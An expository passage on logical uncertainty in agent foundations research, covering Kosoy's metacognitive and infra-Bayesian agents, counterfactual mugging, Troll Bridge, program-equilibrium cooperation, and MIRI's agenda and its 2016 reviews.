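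Kosoy has sketched a metacognitive agent that treats the prior's prediction after each history as a program it can run, and looks for simple patterns in the results. She calls a claim about such a pattern a metahypothesis. One example might be "if the water stays below the red line, no gate setting leads to an overflow within a week". The agent can test this claim on thousands of simulated histories without risking the real dam. It then plans with the claim instead of the full prior.

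A metalearning algorithm searches for metahypotheses by simulation, where mistakes waste only time, and a metacontrol algorithm plans using what the search has found. In practice they would run side by side, with the simulations starting from the agent's current situation. Kosoy wants the agent to be able to exploit a useful simplification whenever the evidence so far makes one available. The sketch offers no guarantee if no simple pattern exists.

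Kosoy had complained that a logical inductor doesn't improve its own method of learning. In her framework, a hypothesis can have the form "the belief described by this code is true". Such a hypothesis may be about programs that refer back to the same belief, and she uses a fixed-point theorem to show that it is still well defined. An agent would count as improving its own learning if it could learn hypotheses of this kind and then use the belief as a prior for whatever it studied next. Kosoy has defined this criterion but hasn't given an algorithm that meets it.

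### Three targets for a regret bound

To say how well a metacognitive agent should do, you need another agent to compare it with. In a repeated version of the two-program example, a new pair arrives each day, and you can run A before choosing a ticket, which costs 10 cents. If A prints 1, you take the ticket on A. If it prints 0, B must print 1, so you take the ticket on B. Either way you get a dollar, which leaves 90 cents after the cost of running A.

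Kosoy compares three possible targets:

| Target | What the comparison policy does | Guaranteed over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average out the computational facts | Takes half a ticket on each program | $50 |
| Metacognitive bound | Runs A, then picks a ticket | $90 |
| Assume all computational facts | Picks a winning ticket at once | $100 |

Averaging out the computational facts means keeping only what the hypothesis implies about the outside world and dropping Γ and the internal interface. The resulting regret target is easy to reach but too weak, because someone who took half a ticket on each program every day would have no regret without ever using the computer.

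If you instead assume that all the computational facts are known, the comparison policy never pays to run anything. An agent that runs A every day falls 10 cents short of that policy each day, so its regret grows without limit. It would do even worse with programs that take a century to run. This standard again requires logical omniscience, this time of the agent's behaviour, and Kosoy says that requiring it leads back to agents like AIXI.

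The metacognitive bound lies between them. The comparison policy is given the true hypothesis, that at least one program prints 1, but it still has to run programs, as the learner does. So a learner can match it only by using its computer well. Kosoy calls this combination of strength and feasibility a sweet spot.

She concludes that such a bound doesn't easily reduce to an ordinary infra-Bayesian one if you treat the agent and its computer as a single unit and consider only how that unit interacts with the world. The two obvious reductions give the $50 and $100 targets. A reduction exists in principle, because a very general theorem lets you express almost any standard of performance as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis with offsets. But she thinks the resulting hypotheses would look so strange that nobody would find them without starting from metacognitive agents.

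A defender of the learning view can answer that she has drawn the boundary between agent and environment in an awkward place. If the computer counts as part of the environment, running A is like paying 10 cents to look into a closed box. The table would be the same for two boxes, at least one of which contains a dollar. Statisticians have long had theories of when information is worth its price.

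The reply works for this game, but programs have features that the boxes lack. A program gives the same output every time it runs, its output can determine the outputs of other programs, and the agent can write its whole model of the world as a program. To use these features, a theory needs a set like Γ that all its hypotheses share, and a rule that connects Γ to what appears on the agent's screen. The learning view can therefore cover logical uncertainty only by adding counterpossible worlds and an interface to them. This supports a modest version of the separate-theory view, in which logical uncertainty needs its own kind of possibilities. The case still supports the learning view about methods, because everything the agent finds out about programs comes from running them or watching the world.

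### Learning about programs by asking questions

This helps only if an agent can learn useful hypotheses about programs in a reasonable time. Kosoy's main suggestion is to borrow from automata theory. A tree automaton is a finite table that labels an expression from its smallest parts outwards. For instance, to tell whether an arithmetical expression is odd, you need only two labels, "even" and "odd", and a table of how they combine under addition and multiplication.

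Such a table can predict the results of computations that nobody could finish. For example, starting with 3 and squaring repeatedly, 1,000 times in all, gives a number with more than 10^300 digits. The table has an entry for "odd times odd is odd", so we can work out in 1,000 quick steps that this number is odd.

Researchers on learning automata have proved many discouraging results, but one approach has worked well. It allows the learner two kinds of question:

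- What does the unknown automaton do with this input?
- Is my current guess right, and if not, on what input does it fail?

Suppose you want to learn which expressions built from 0, 1, addition and multiplication are odd and which are even. You run the expression 0, see an even number, and guess that everything is even. You get back a counterexample, the expression 1. You now use two labels, even and odd, and run the eight short expressions from 0 + 0 to 1 × 1 to fill in their addition and multiplication tables. Your next guess has no counterexample. In general, known algorithms find the correct automaton with a number of questions polynomial in its size.

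An agent with a computer can ask the first kind of question by running a program. It has nobody to answer the second kind, but there are substitutes. If the agent knows which expressions are likely to come up, it can draw some at random and check them. A table that is wrong about more than 1% of expressions would pass 300 random checks less than 5% of the time. If the agent instead has to answer a stream of questions and learns the right answers afterwards, it can use its current table until the table gives a wrong answer. Each wrong answer is a counterexample, so the total number of mistakes is also polynomial.

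Kosoy hopes to do the same for planning. The agent would guess a simple automaton that describes a prior that takes too much computation to evaluate, plan with the automaton, and compare the plan's predicted reward with its reward on samples from the prior. A shortfall would show that the guess was wrong. This requires the agent to sample from its prior quickly, plan quickly with the automaton, and turn a shortfall into a specific counterexample. She asks whether all this can work together.

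The size of the table is another obstacle. A table for the last six digits of a number needs a million labels, and the part for addition alone has 10^12 entries, although one line is enough to describe the whole table. Kosoy wants the number of questions to grow with the length of that description. She has proposed a language called string machines for writing such descriptions, but learning them efficiently is an open problem.

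Some properties also have no finite table. Primality is one, because the primes never settle into a repeating pattern. An automaton could still support an incomplete hypothesis, such as "even numbers above 2 are not prime", without determining which odd numbers are prime.

### Proofs and sketches

The results proved so far concern learners that have incomplete hypotheses about the outside world but no computer to experiment with. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a regret bound for bandit problems whose hypotheses are credal sets. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound over T rounds grows like the square root of T, as it does for comparable bandits with ordinary probabilities. The paper left open when a learner could achieve this bound efficiently and how to extend the result to reinforcement learning.

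Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy took up the extension in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Their setting includes problems where an action also changes which situation the agent faces next, provided there are few enough situations to list in a table. They do not address computing time. While the work was in progress, Kosoy wrote that it had important connections to logical induction and was starting to give a unified picture of the two approaches.

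Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learner for one special case. In that case, arms and outcomes are points inside balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. The equations usually allow many average outcomes, and the adversary, Murphy, may choose any of them.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner at first underestimates how badly an arm can turn out. It plays the arm with the best worst case until the average result falls clearly outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Over T rounds, it can enlarge the ellipsoid only about log T times. A simple version that plays in blocks of fixed length has regret of order T^(2/3), and a refined version that ends each block as soon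 as the evidence is strong enough reduces this to about √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 10,000 and 1,000. The learner may never discover the whole true hypothesis, but it misses only possibilities that Murphy never uses.

Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency requires regret per round to shrink to zero at a definite rate. If regret per round only had to shrink to zero eventually, any slow learner could qualify by postponing its long computations until enough rounds had passed to provide the time for them.

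Small changes make their problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, or if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In these cases planning itself is NP-hard, so even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't efficiently find the best arm. You are in much the same position at the reservoir. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is hard, so a fast planner alone wouldn't solve the problem.

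Work on metacognitive agents so far consists of definitions, the comparison of targets and the sketch for dealing with traps. In a comment added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* after its publication, Kosoy wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important but still lacked an in-depth analysis. The strongest form of the claim that learning can absorb logical uncertainty therefore depends on a regret bound that nobody has yet proved. The theorems of 2024 to 2026 make the claim more plausible by showing that agents can learn from incomplete hypotheses. The hardness results suggest that efficient versions will need carefully chosen hypothesis classes.

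### One belief about computations and physics

A metacognitive agent still treats itself as separate from the world, with actions going out and observations coming in. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes this boundary. Each of its hypotheses consists of a set of possible physical states, Φ, and a joint belief about computations (Γ) and physics (Φ).

Suppose you are certain of the laws that govern the river but unsure what they imply for the dam. Your Φ contains "overflow" and "no overflow". Your joint belief allows two combinations, "F prints 1 and the dam overflows" and "F prints 0 and the dam holds". You express your certainty about the laws by ruling out the other two combinations, and your uncertainty about their consequences by leaving the first two open. If you were also unsure of the laws, you would add other hypotheses, which might connect the dam to a different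 program or describe the river with a different Φ. The same framework therefore represents both kinds of uncertainty, with logical uncertainty inside each hypothesis and empirical uncertainty between hypotheses.

The guarantees Kosoy hopes for would cover logical and empirical uncertainty in the same way. In the AXRP interview, she said that an agent that can run a harmless experiment should do as well as if it had known the result from the start, and that the same should hold for a program it can run without penalty. She and Appel had not proved such bounds for physicalist agents.

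The difference between the two kinds of fact appears in the theory's central construction, the bridge transform, which determines which computations the physical world runs. To find out whether the river runs F, you compare the probabilities of different outcomes if F printed 0 with their probabilities if F printed 1. At the reservoir, the two probability distributions don't overlap, so the river certainly runs F. Now suppose the water follows F with probability 0.7, and otherwise the dam overflows whatever F prints. An overflow is then certain if F prints 1 and has probability 0.3 if F prints 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the river runs F with probability at least 0.7.

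The comparison makes sense only if your beliefs leave F's output open, which requires a credal set rather than a precise credence such as 50%. Kosoy explained in the discussion of the paper that, with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform implies roughly that the universe is always running every program. So this theory needs imprecise beliefs about computations even to describe physics.

A physicalist agent's losses also depend on what programs print and which programs the universe runs, and never directly on Φ. The agent can care about a flood only because of the computations the flood runs or stops, such as those that make up the lives of people downstream.

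This had an awkward consequence, which Kosoy called the strongest objection to the theory. You can never rule out that the world is running additional programs in some finer detail you haven't described. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore can't usefully want a program not to run, because in the worst case it always runs. Its preferences have to satisfy a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs is never worse. The destruction of the universe would then be the worst possible outcome, even compared with a universe full of suffering. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note that there is a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

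Kosoy doesn't think physicalism adds anything to the theory of logical uncertainty itself. In her view, infra-Bayesianism handles part of that problem and the attached computer handles more, while physicalism applies the result to agents who are part of the world they reason about. But physicalism gives computations a more basic role than physical states. Every hypothesis shares the same Γ, while each can have its own Φ, and the agent discards Φ once it has applied the bridge transform. When a reader asked what the physical states were for if they disappeared, Kosoy answered that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without them, though the agent may still need them to say which hypotheses are simple.

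## Decisions that depend on a mathematical fact or another agent's program

An agent can find out what a program prints by running it. But sometimes the agent's reward depends on what it would have done if the program had printed something else, which running the program doesn't reveal. Such decisions are a hard test for the view that uncertainty about a digit of π can be treated like uncertainty about a coin flip.

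### Paying up after the coin lands tails

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being who never lies and always predicts your choices correctly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

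| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you could commit before the toss, you would choose to pay. Once you know the coin landed tails, conditioning leaves only the "tails" column, where refusing is better by $100.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, recommends paying. An updateless agent uses the credences it had before it observed anything to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that such an agent can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the other way round.

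The conflict can arise without a perfect predictor, as in an equivalent card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she is tempted to show it and lose nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks, so if she shows her low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high. She will then lose a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers one half and she loses only 25 cents per game, so she does better by keeping even her low cards hidden.

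"Before the toss" has a clear meaning here. A world with heads and a world with tails are both consistent, and you gave each a credence of one half. Omega can predict what you would do on tails by running a copy of you that sees tails. Seeing the coin tells you which world you are in, but it doesn't change what would happen in either.

### The same offer with a digit of π

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega tells you that the digit is 8 and, because it is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid in the even case. Someone who started with a credence of one half in each parity would value the policy of paying at $4,950, as before.

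But it is now harder to say what Omega predicts. Suppose Omega uses the next digit of π, which is 5. Omega has to work out what you would do if the digit were even. If you always check Omega's claims, you would calculate the digit and find that it is odd, so it isn't clear what "if it were even" means.

Nesov's answer is that Omega edits your program. A procedure in the program calculates the digit and tests whether it is odd. Omega replaces the result of that test with "even" and runs the rest. The altered program contains no contradiction because it is a different program from yours.

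Surgery works best when everything you know about the digit comes from one identifiable procedure. A reader asked whether you should also pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0. To find out what you would do if 0 were odd, Omega would have to alter nearly everything you know about arithmetic, and the reader concluded that Omega's prediction would be "more or less arbitrary". The difficulty disappears if Omega only needs to know what you would do if told that the digit is even, because it can give your program that message and see what the program does.

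### Choosing where to start

The other difficulty is what "before knowing the digit" means. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an online post based on a problem of Wei Dai's, gives an argument for paying that makes this difficulty hard to avoid. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of π has to write a successor that can. Omega will make its offer to the successor, and the AI will keep the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

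An AI with a credence of one half in each parity accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays. The successor must hand over $100 even if the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To act as its maker wanted, the successor needs a logical prior, a permanent record of credences from before anyone did the calculation.

Which calculations the prior should leave out makes a difference. If q is your starting credence that Omega will ask you for money, paying is the better policy when

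(1 − q) × 10,000 > q × 100,

which means that q is below about 99%. Someone who starts before calculating the digit has q = 0.5 and pays. Someone who starts after calculating it has q = 1 and refuses.

The coin has the same problem, which supports the learning view. If you start from your beliefs before the toss, you pay. If you start from your beliefs just after the coin leaves Omega's thumb, when a high-speed camera has already made you 99.9% confident of tails, you refuse. The laws of probability don't determine how far back you should go. The post similarly describes both the logical prior and the ordinary prior over physics as arbitrary choices by whoever builds the agent.

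You can sometimes replace the logical prior with an ordinary one. Nesov noted that if Omega picks the position of the digit at random, that position plays the same role as the coin. A discussion titled *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* extends this to uncertainty about what kind of number Omega would use. If you expected Omega to use the first digit of some enormous tower of exponents, you could apply Benford's law, under which that digit is odd about 61% of the time. Paying would then be worth about $6,050 on average. This doesn't help if you are sure Omega would have used the millionth digit of π regardless.

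The comparison between the two priors is also limited, because an updateless agent has to work out the best policy from its starting point. With the coin, you can imagine an earlier self who hasn't seen the toss but can do every calculation needed to compare policies, whereas with the digit, the earlier self must be missing the results of some calculations, which may include the ones it needs to choose well. An earlier self who knew no arithmetic couldn't even work out that paying is worth $4,950. Demski and Garrabrant add that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, while a real agent has to think of new possibilities over time. They list being updateless about logic as an unsolved problem.

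Nobody has found a satisfactory logical prior either. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a 2013 attempt that gives each complete theory, consistent or not, a "quality" equal to the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A statement's quality is that of the highest-quality theory containing it. The attempt had problems when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of π were different.

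Counterfactual mugging gives us little reason to use different norms for coins and digits, since both require a starting point. It gives us a better reason to include counterpossible worlds. With the digit, a theory also has to specify what the agent would do in those worlds, which requires something like Nesov's surgery.

### How a proof can keep an agent off a bridge

An agent can also be uncertain about a mathematical fact concerning its own choice. If it knows its own program, it can try to prove what it will do, but this can go wrong because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S. The axioms can't prove that conditional for every sentence, because they would then prove false sentences too.

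Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof that it would get more by taking the five, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. Let S be the claim "if it takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". If S were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the five. S would then be true, because the agent would get $5, and the second half of S counts as true when the agent doesn't take the ten. All of this is provable from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem S is provable too. An agent that searches for long enough therefore takes the five.

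One remedy is the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it is certain it won't take. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it can then never prove that it won't take the ten. The rule also avoids dividing by zero when the agent conditions on an action to which it assigns zero credence.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat which show that the chicken rule can backfire. An agent earns 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. It chooses as follows:

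- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence that it will stay is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise, it compares the expected reward given that it crosses with the expected reward given that it stays. It takes the better option, and stays if they are equal.

If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule on the first line, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

Let S be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent is certain of everything its axioms prove, and it can reason like this:

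1. Suppose S is provable. If the agent's credence that it will cross is above 0, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it stays.
2. If it crosses anyway, its credence that it would cross must have been 0.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if S is provable, S is true.
4. The axioms prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem they prove S.
5. The agent is now certain that crossing would end in an explosion, and it stays.

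The agent refuses to cross without weighing the risk. It is certain that crossing would cause the explosion, so it would refuse even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point. Refusing could be sensible if the agent had weighed the risk, but with a credence of 1% that it would cross for a dumb reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8.

One reader thought the agent was being reasonable, since it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously crazy, but he compared it to thinking about a chess move. A player considering giving up their queen shouldn't reason that only a lunatic would do so and that their later moves would therefore be terrible. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it insane.

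Dropping logical omniscience doesn't solve the problem. According to Demski, the problem still arises if the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. An agent that estimates its rewards by logical induction might cross safely for years, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

### Looking for an empirical version

To test whether the problem is special to logic, you can try to build a Troll Bridge for an agent that learns only from rewards. Such an agent has to explore, meaning that it sometimes tries an action just to see what happens. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. An agent that starts out pessimistic will never learn that crossing can be safe. But one that starts out optimistic will cross because it expects to do well, earn 10 every time, and keep crossing. This failure therefore depends on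 the agent's prior, whereas the agent in the proof refuses to cross whatever its prior.

The troll could be stricter and punish every crossing that isn't justified by a record of safe crossings. No agent could then succeed, because even its first safe crossing would require such a record, so we wouldn't blame it for staying put. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski requires a real Troll Bridge to stop the agent whatever its initial beliefs, while still leaving it a safe way across. The first troll doesn't stop the agent under all initial beliefs, and the stricter troll leaves no safe way across.

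The closest ordinary case is a puzzle called the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone who judges each action by what it would be evidence for refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise treats crossing as evidence against its own sanity, but it infers this from a proof about its own program rather than from an observed correlation between crossing and explosions.

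Demski hasn't found an empirical problem that meets both requirements, which suggests that Troll Bridge affects only agents that treat proofs as binding. Kosoy asked him for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it doesn't treat proofs as binding, and he said he didn't think he could give one. He found it plausible that such agents would learn to cross by discarding the hypotheses that fail at the bridge. That would solve the problem in practice but leave open how an agent that does reason logically should think about crossing.

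Demski himself suggests separating the reward the agent expects given that it crosses from its estimate of the reward that crossing would cause, and having the agent act on the second number. He argues that the two should agree in real situations, because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the agent. But they could differ in a situation that the agent only supposes. In step 1 of the proof, the first number drops to −10 and the second can stay at 10, so the agent crosses for a good reason, the bridge survives, and the proof fails. Demski had not worked out a theory in which the numbers behave this way.

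### Two programs that read each other

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

If your choice has no effect on the other player's, and p is your credence that they will cooperate, you expect 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Defecting is therefore better whatever p is. The other player reasons in the same way, so you both get 1 instead of the 2 you would each get if you both cooperated.

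That argument can fail when the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) reviews several programs that use this access. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it also defects against a program that differs from it by a single space.

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each will find the proof and cooperate, so S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, since there is no proof to find, provided the axioms prove only true facts about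 the programs. Andrew Critch showed that two copies with a limit on the length of their proofs can also cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it has to be is an open problem.

FairBot has nothing to go on until it finds a proof. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to form a credence that the program will cooperate. But a single credence p isn't enough, because 2p + 1 is always more than 2p. The agent needs two credences, a that its opponent will cooperate if it cooperates, and b that its opponent will cooperate if it defects. It should then cooperate if

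2a > 2b + 1.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. To get both numbers, it has to reason about an action it won't take, as the agent at the bridge did. Logical induction also doesn't guarantee good credences by the time the game starts.

Kosoy thinks that modelling the players as theorem provers is poorly motivated. In her exchange with Demski, she proposed studying a population of learners that meet in pairs, see each other's code, and then play once. Over many games they could learn how to reason about code. Suppose a learner finds that, among opponents with a certain kind of program, 90% cooperate with players who cooperate and 20% cooperate with players who defect. It then has a and b without proving anything.

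To estimate b correctly, though, it would have to observe how opponents treat players whose usual policy is to defect. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read the applicant's code. The interviewer might still hire an applicant who steals only as a rare random experiment, since the theft can't be predicted, but wouldn't hire one whose policy is to steal. Similarly, a learner that occasionally defects at random could find that its opponents still cooperate and that defecting earns 3. If it then made defection its policy, its next opponents would see this in its code and might not cooperate.

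### Programs that keep an answer ready

In Kosoy's other proposal, each program receives the other's code and must have an answer ready at every step. The run has a fixed chance of stopping after each step, and when it stops, each program's current answer becomes its move. The programs play only once, but the uncertain stopping time makes the game resemble a long series of rounds.

In repeated games, the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Kosoy's analogue starts by showing "cooperate" and simulates the other program. When the simulation begins to produce answers, the analogue shows those instead.

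Suppose the run has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, so that it lasts 100 steps on average, and that the copying program always shows what its opponent showed 20 steps earlier. Two copying programs show "cooperate" throughout and get 2 each. A program that always defects gets 3 if the run stops within the first 20 steps, before the copier reacts, and 1 if it stops later. The chance of stopping that early is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, so the defector averages

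0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 ≈ 1.36.

More complicated patterns of defection don't work either. With these payoffs, showing "defect" at some step gains you 1 point if the run stops there, whatever your opponent is showing. But it makes the copier show "defect" 20 steps later, which loses you 2 points if the run stops then. The run is 0.99^20, or about 82%, as likely to stop at the later step as at the earlier one, so each step of defection loses an expected 1.64 points for every point it gains. Neither copier can do better by switching to another program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

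If the chance of stopping were 10% per step, the defector would average about 2.76, and cooperation would break down. With a delay of 20 steps, cooperation requires a chance of stopping below about 3.4% per step. This agrees with Kosoy's condition that the run must be likely enough to continue.

The delay also has to stay short. Suppose the copier needed two steps to simulate each step of its opponent. If a program began defecting at step 100, the copier would not detect it until step 200. A run that has reached step 100 has only a 37% chance of reaching step 200, so the defector gains 1 point and loses only 0.73 on average.

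FairBot never cooperates with a defector, while the copier does if the run stops early. However, the copier only has to run its opponent's code and needs no theorem about provability, which suits the learning view. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so Kosoy's example shows that cooperation can last, but not that learners would reach it. She suggested looking for more robust kinds of equilibrium among programs with limited memory.

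### One decision as part of a sequence

To apply the learning view to these puzzles, you can treat each decision as one of a sequence, since learners need more than one attempt. Demski accepts much of this. He developed averaging decision theory, which picks the strategy with the best average result so far. It can handle counterfactual mugging with digits of π. Suppose Omega has made the offer for 100 different digits, half of them even. An agent that always pays has won $10,000 fifty times and lost $100 fifty times, an average gain of $4,950 per offer. The agent can get the probability of one half from this record instead of from a logical prior.

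But the result depends on the sequence. If Omega had used the 10,000th digit all 100 times, the agent that always pays would have lost $10,000, and an agent following the method would refuse. The offer you face now, about the 10,000th digit, could belong to either sequence. Whoever chooses the sequence therefore determines whether the agent pays, and Demski acknowledged that his method leaves this choice to the people who train the agent.

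Jack Gallagher proposed a condition to prevent this. We can define a decision problem as a sequence to judge how well an agent learns, but the agent must not know or care which sequence we chose. Averaging decision theory violates this condition. To meet it, the agent has to look for similar cases itself, including imaginary ones like those Demski wants agents to practise on.

Insurers have a similar task when they group drivers, but an empirical learner at least starts with the order in which things happened to it. Mathematical facts have no such order. To an agent that has just calculated the 10,000th digit, the digit's parity resembles the parities of other digits, half of which are odd, but it also resembles 2 + 2 = 4 and everything else the agent has already worked out. The first comparison favours paying Omega and the second favours refusing. Gallagher's condition stops the designer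 from making that choice for the agent, but it doesn't give the agent a way to make it.

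## What each answer implies for research priorities

MIRI's researchers worked on puzzles about Omega and exploding bridges because they wanted to design AI systems whose reasoning people could trust. Someone who thinks logical uncertainty needs its own theory has a reason to develop that theory first, while someone who holds the learning view will work on a better theory of learning instead, expecting the answer to come from there.

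### MIRI's agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made logical uncertainty one of four topics in the design of reliable agents, along with how an agent can model a world it is part of, decision theory, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. They argued that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it works out the consequences of a plan, the effects of running some software, or the implications of an observation. Almost all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human system would be of this kind, so trusting the system would require trusting this reasoning.

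They set two technical problems. The first was to say what a limited reasoner should count as possible. They suggested any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences in which she has not yet found a contradiction. The second was to find a good prior over sentences of arithmetic that a program could approximate more and more closely. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had described a desirable prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it.

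Soares and Fallenstein wanted a solution that would describe good reasoning in general, much as Shannon had described ideal play in chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because moves don't follow necessarily from the position on the board the way each step of a calculation follows from the one before. In 1950, Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut without understanding what it approximates.

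They also expected the other topics to depend on this one. A decision theory has to specify what would happen if a program did something it doesn't in fact do. An agent that designs a smarter successor can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning without checking each step.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems, and that would help in particular with alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that are good for people. They acknowledged that logical uncertainty sounds to some people like general AI theory, but replied that while engineers might build a very capable system from methods they don't understand, they probably couldn't align it.

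### What the reviewers thought

In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy asked outside experts and its own advisers to assess some of MIRI's work. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes six reviews of the two papers that split logical uncertainty into logical relations and frequencies.

One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on logical relations, saw the probability that a computation outputs 3 as part of a broader question about how decision makers with limited resources should compute probabilities, which is close to the learning view. The reviewer found that question very interesting but didn't think the paper helped much with it. The running time of the paper's algorithm is doubly exponential in the number of rounds. If n rounds took 2^(2^n) steps, five rounds would take about four billion steps and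 ten would take about 10^308. The reviewer also suspected that there would be no general way to tell how close the algorithm's credence was to its final value if it were stopped early.

An Open Philanthropy adviser distinguished powerful reasoning from safe reasoning. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if its credences are well calibrated. But an inductively coherent system could stay certain of an unproved claim until its computing budget runs out, provided it would eventually correct the mistake if it kept computing.

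This adviser preferred research on whether a particular system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of double Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will lead to and relies on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to estimate that action's value, which gives the correct average of 0 in this example.

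The paper on frequencies got no better reviews. One outside reviewer found it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original question comes from a lack of it. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The advisers rated both papers as either "less promising than usual" for AI safety or having "no special claim to relevance" to it.

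The adviser who reviewed the paper on frequencies nevertheless gave a good argument for studying logical uncertainty. A statistician whose hypothesis class leaves out the truth has a problem that is very hard to analyse. She could switch to an enormous class that she hopes contains the truth, such as all programs up to some great length. She then only has to find the right program, but she can't run them all, so she has to take shortcuts, which lead to mistakes the adviser called "computational error". A theory of logical uncertainty might tell her how far to trust her conclusions despite the shortcuts.

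But the adviser doubted that a large class of hypotheses necessarily contains the truth, and preferred to build systems that cope with having the wrong hypotheses. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism starts from the same concern. However, her quoted priors turn uncertainty about the world into uncertainty about computations, and so use the strategy the adviser doubted, which is to rely on a large class.

### Soares's reply

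Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was especially compelling alone. They interested him because attempts to combine their methods had led to logical induction, which MIRI was about to publish. He considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress, since the existing ideals of induction were uncomputable and he wasn't looking for practical algorithms.

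Soares didn't expect advanced AI systems to be theorem provers. He said MIRI studied sentences of arithmetic because mathematicians already had good tools for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would be happy to use better tools. This supports the learning view on methods, because it implies that formal logic is a convenient starting point that a theory of bounded reasoning need not include.

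Soares also reversed the learning view by describing uncertainty about the physical world as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, plus uncertainty about where in the universe we are. On this account, someone who knew the laws and the complete initial state of the universe could be unsure about the coin in the box only because she hadn't done the calculation or didn't know which of the universe's many boxes was in front of her. Soares concluded that good tools for logical uncertainty would probably also handle empirical uncertainty.

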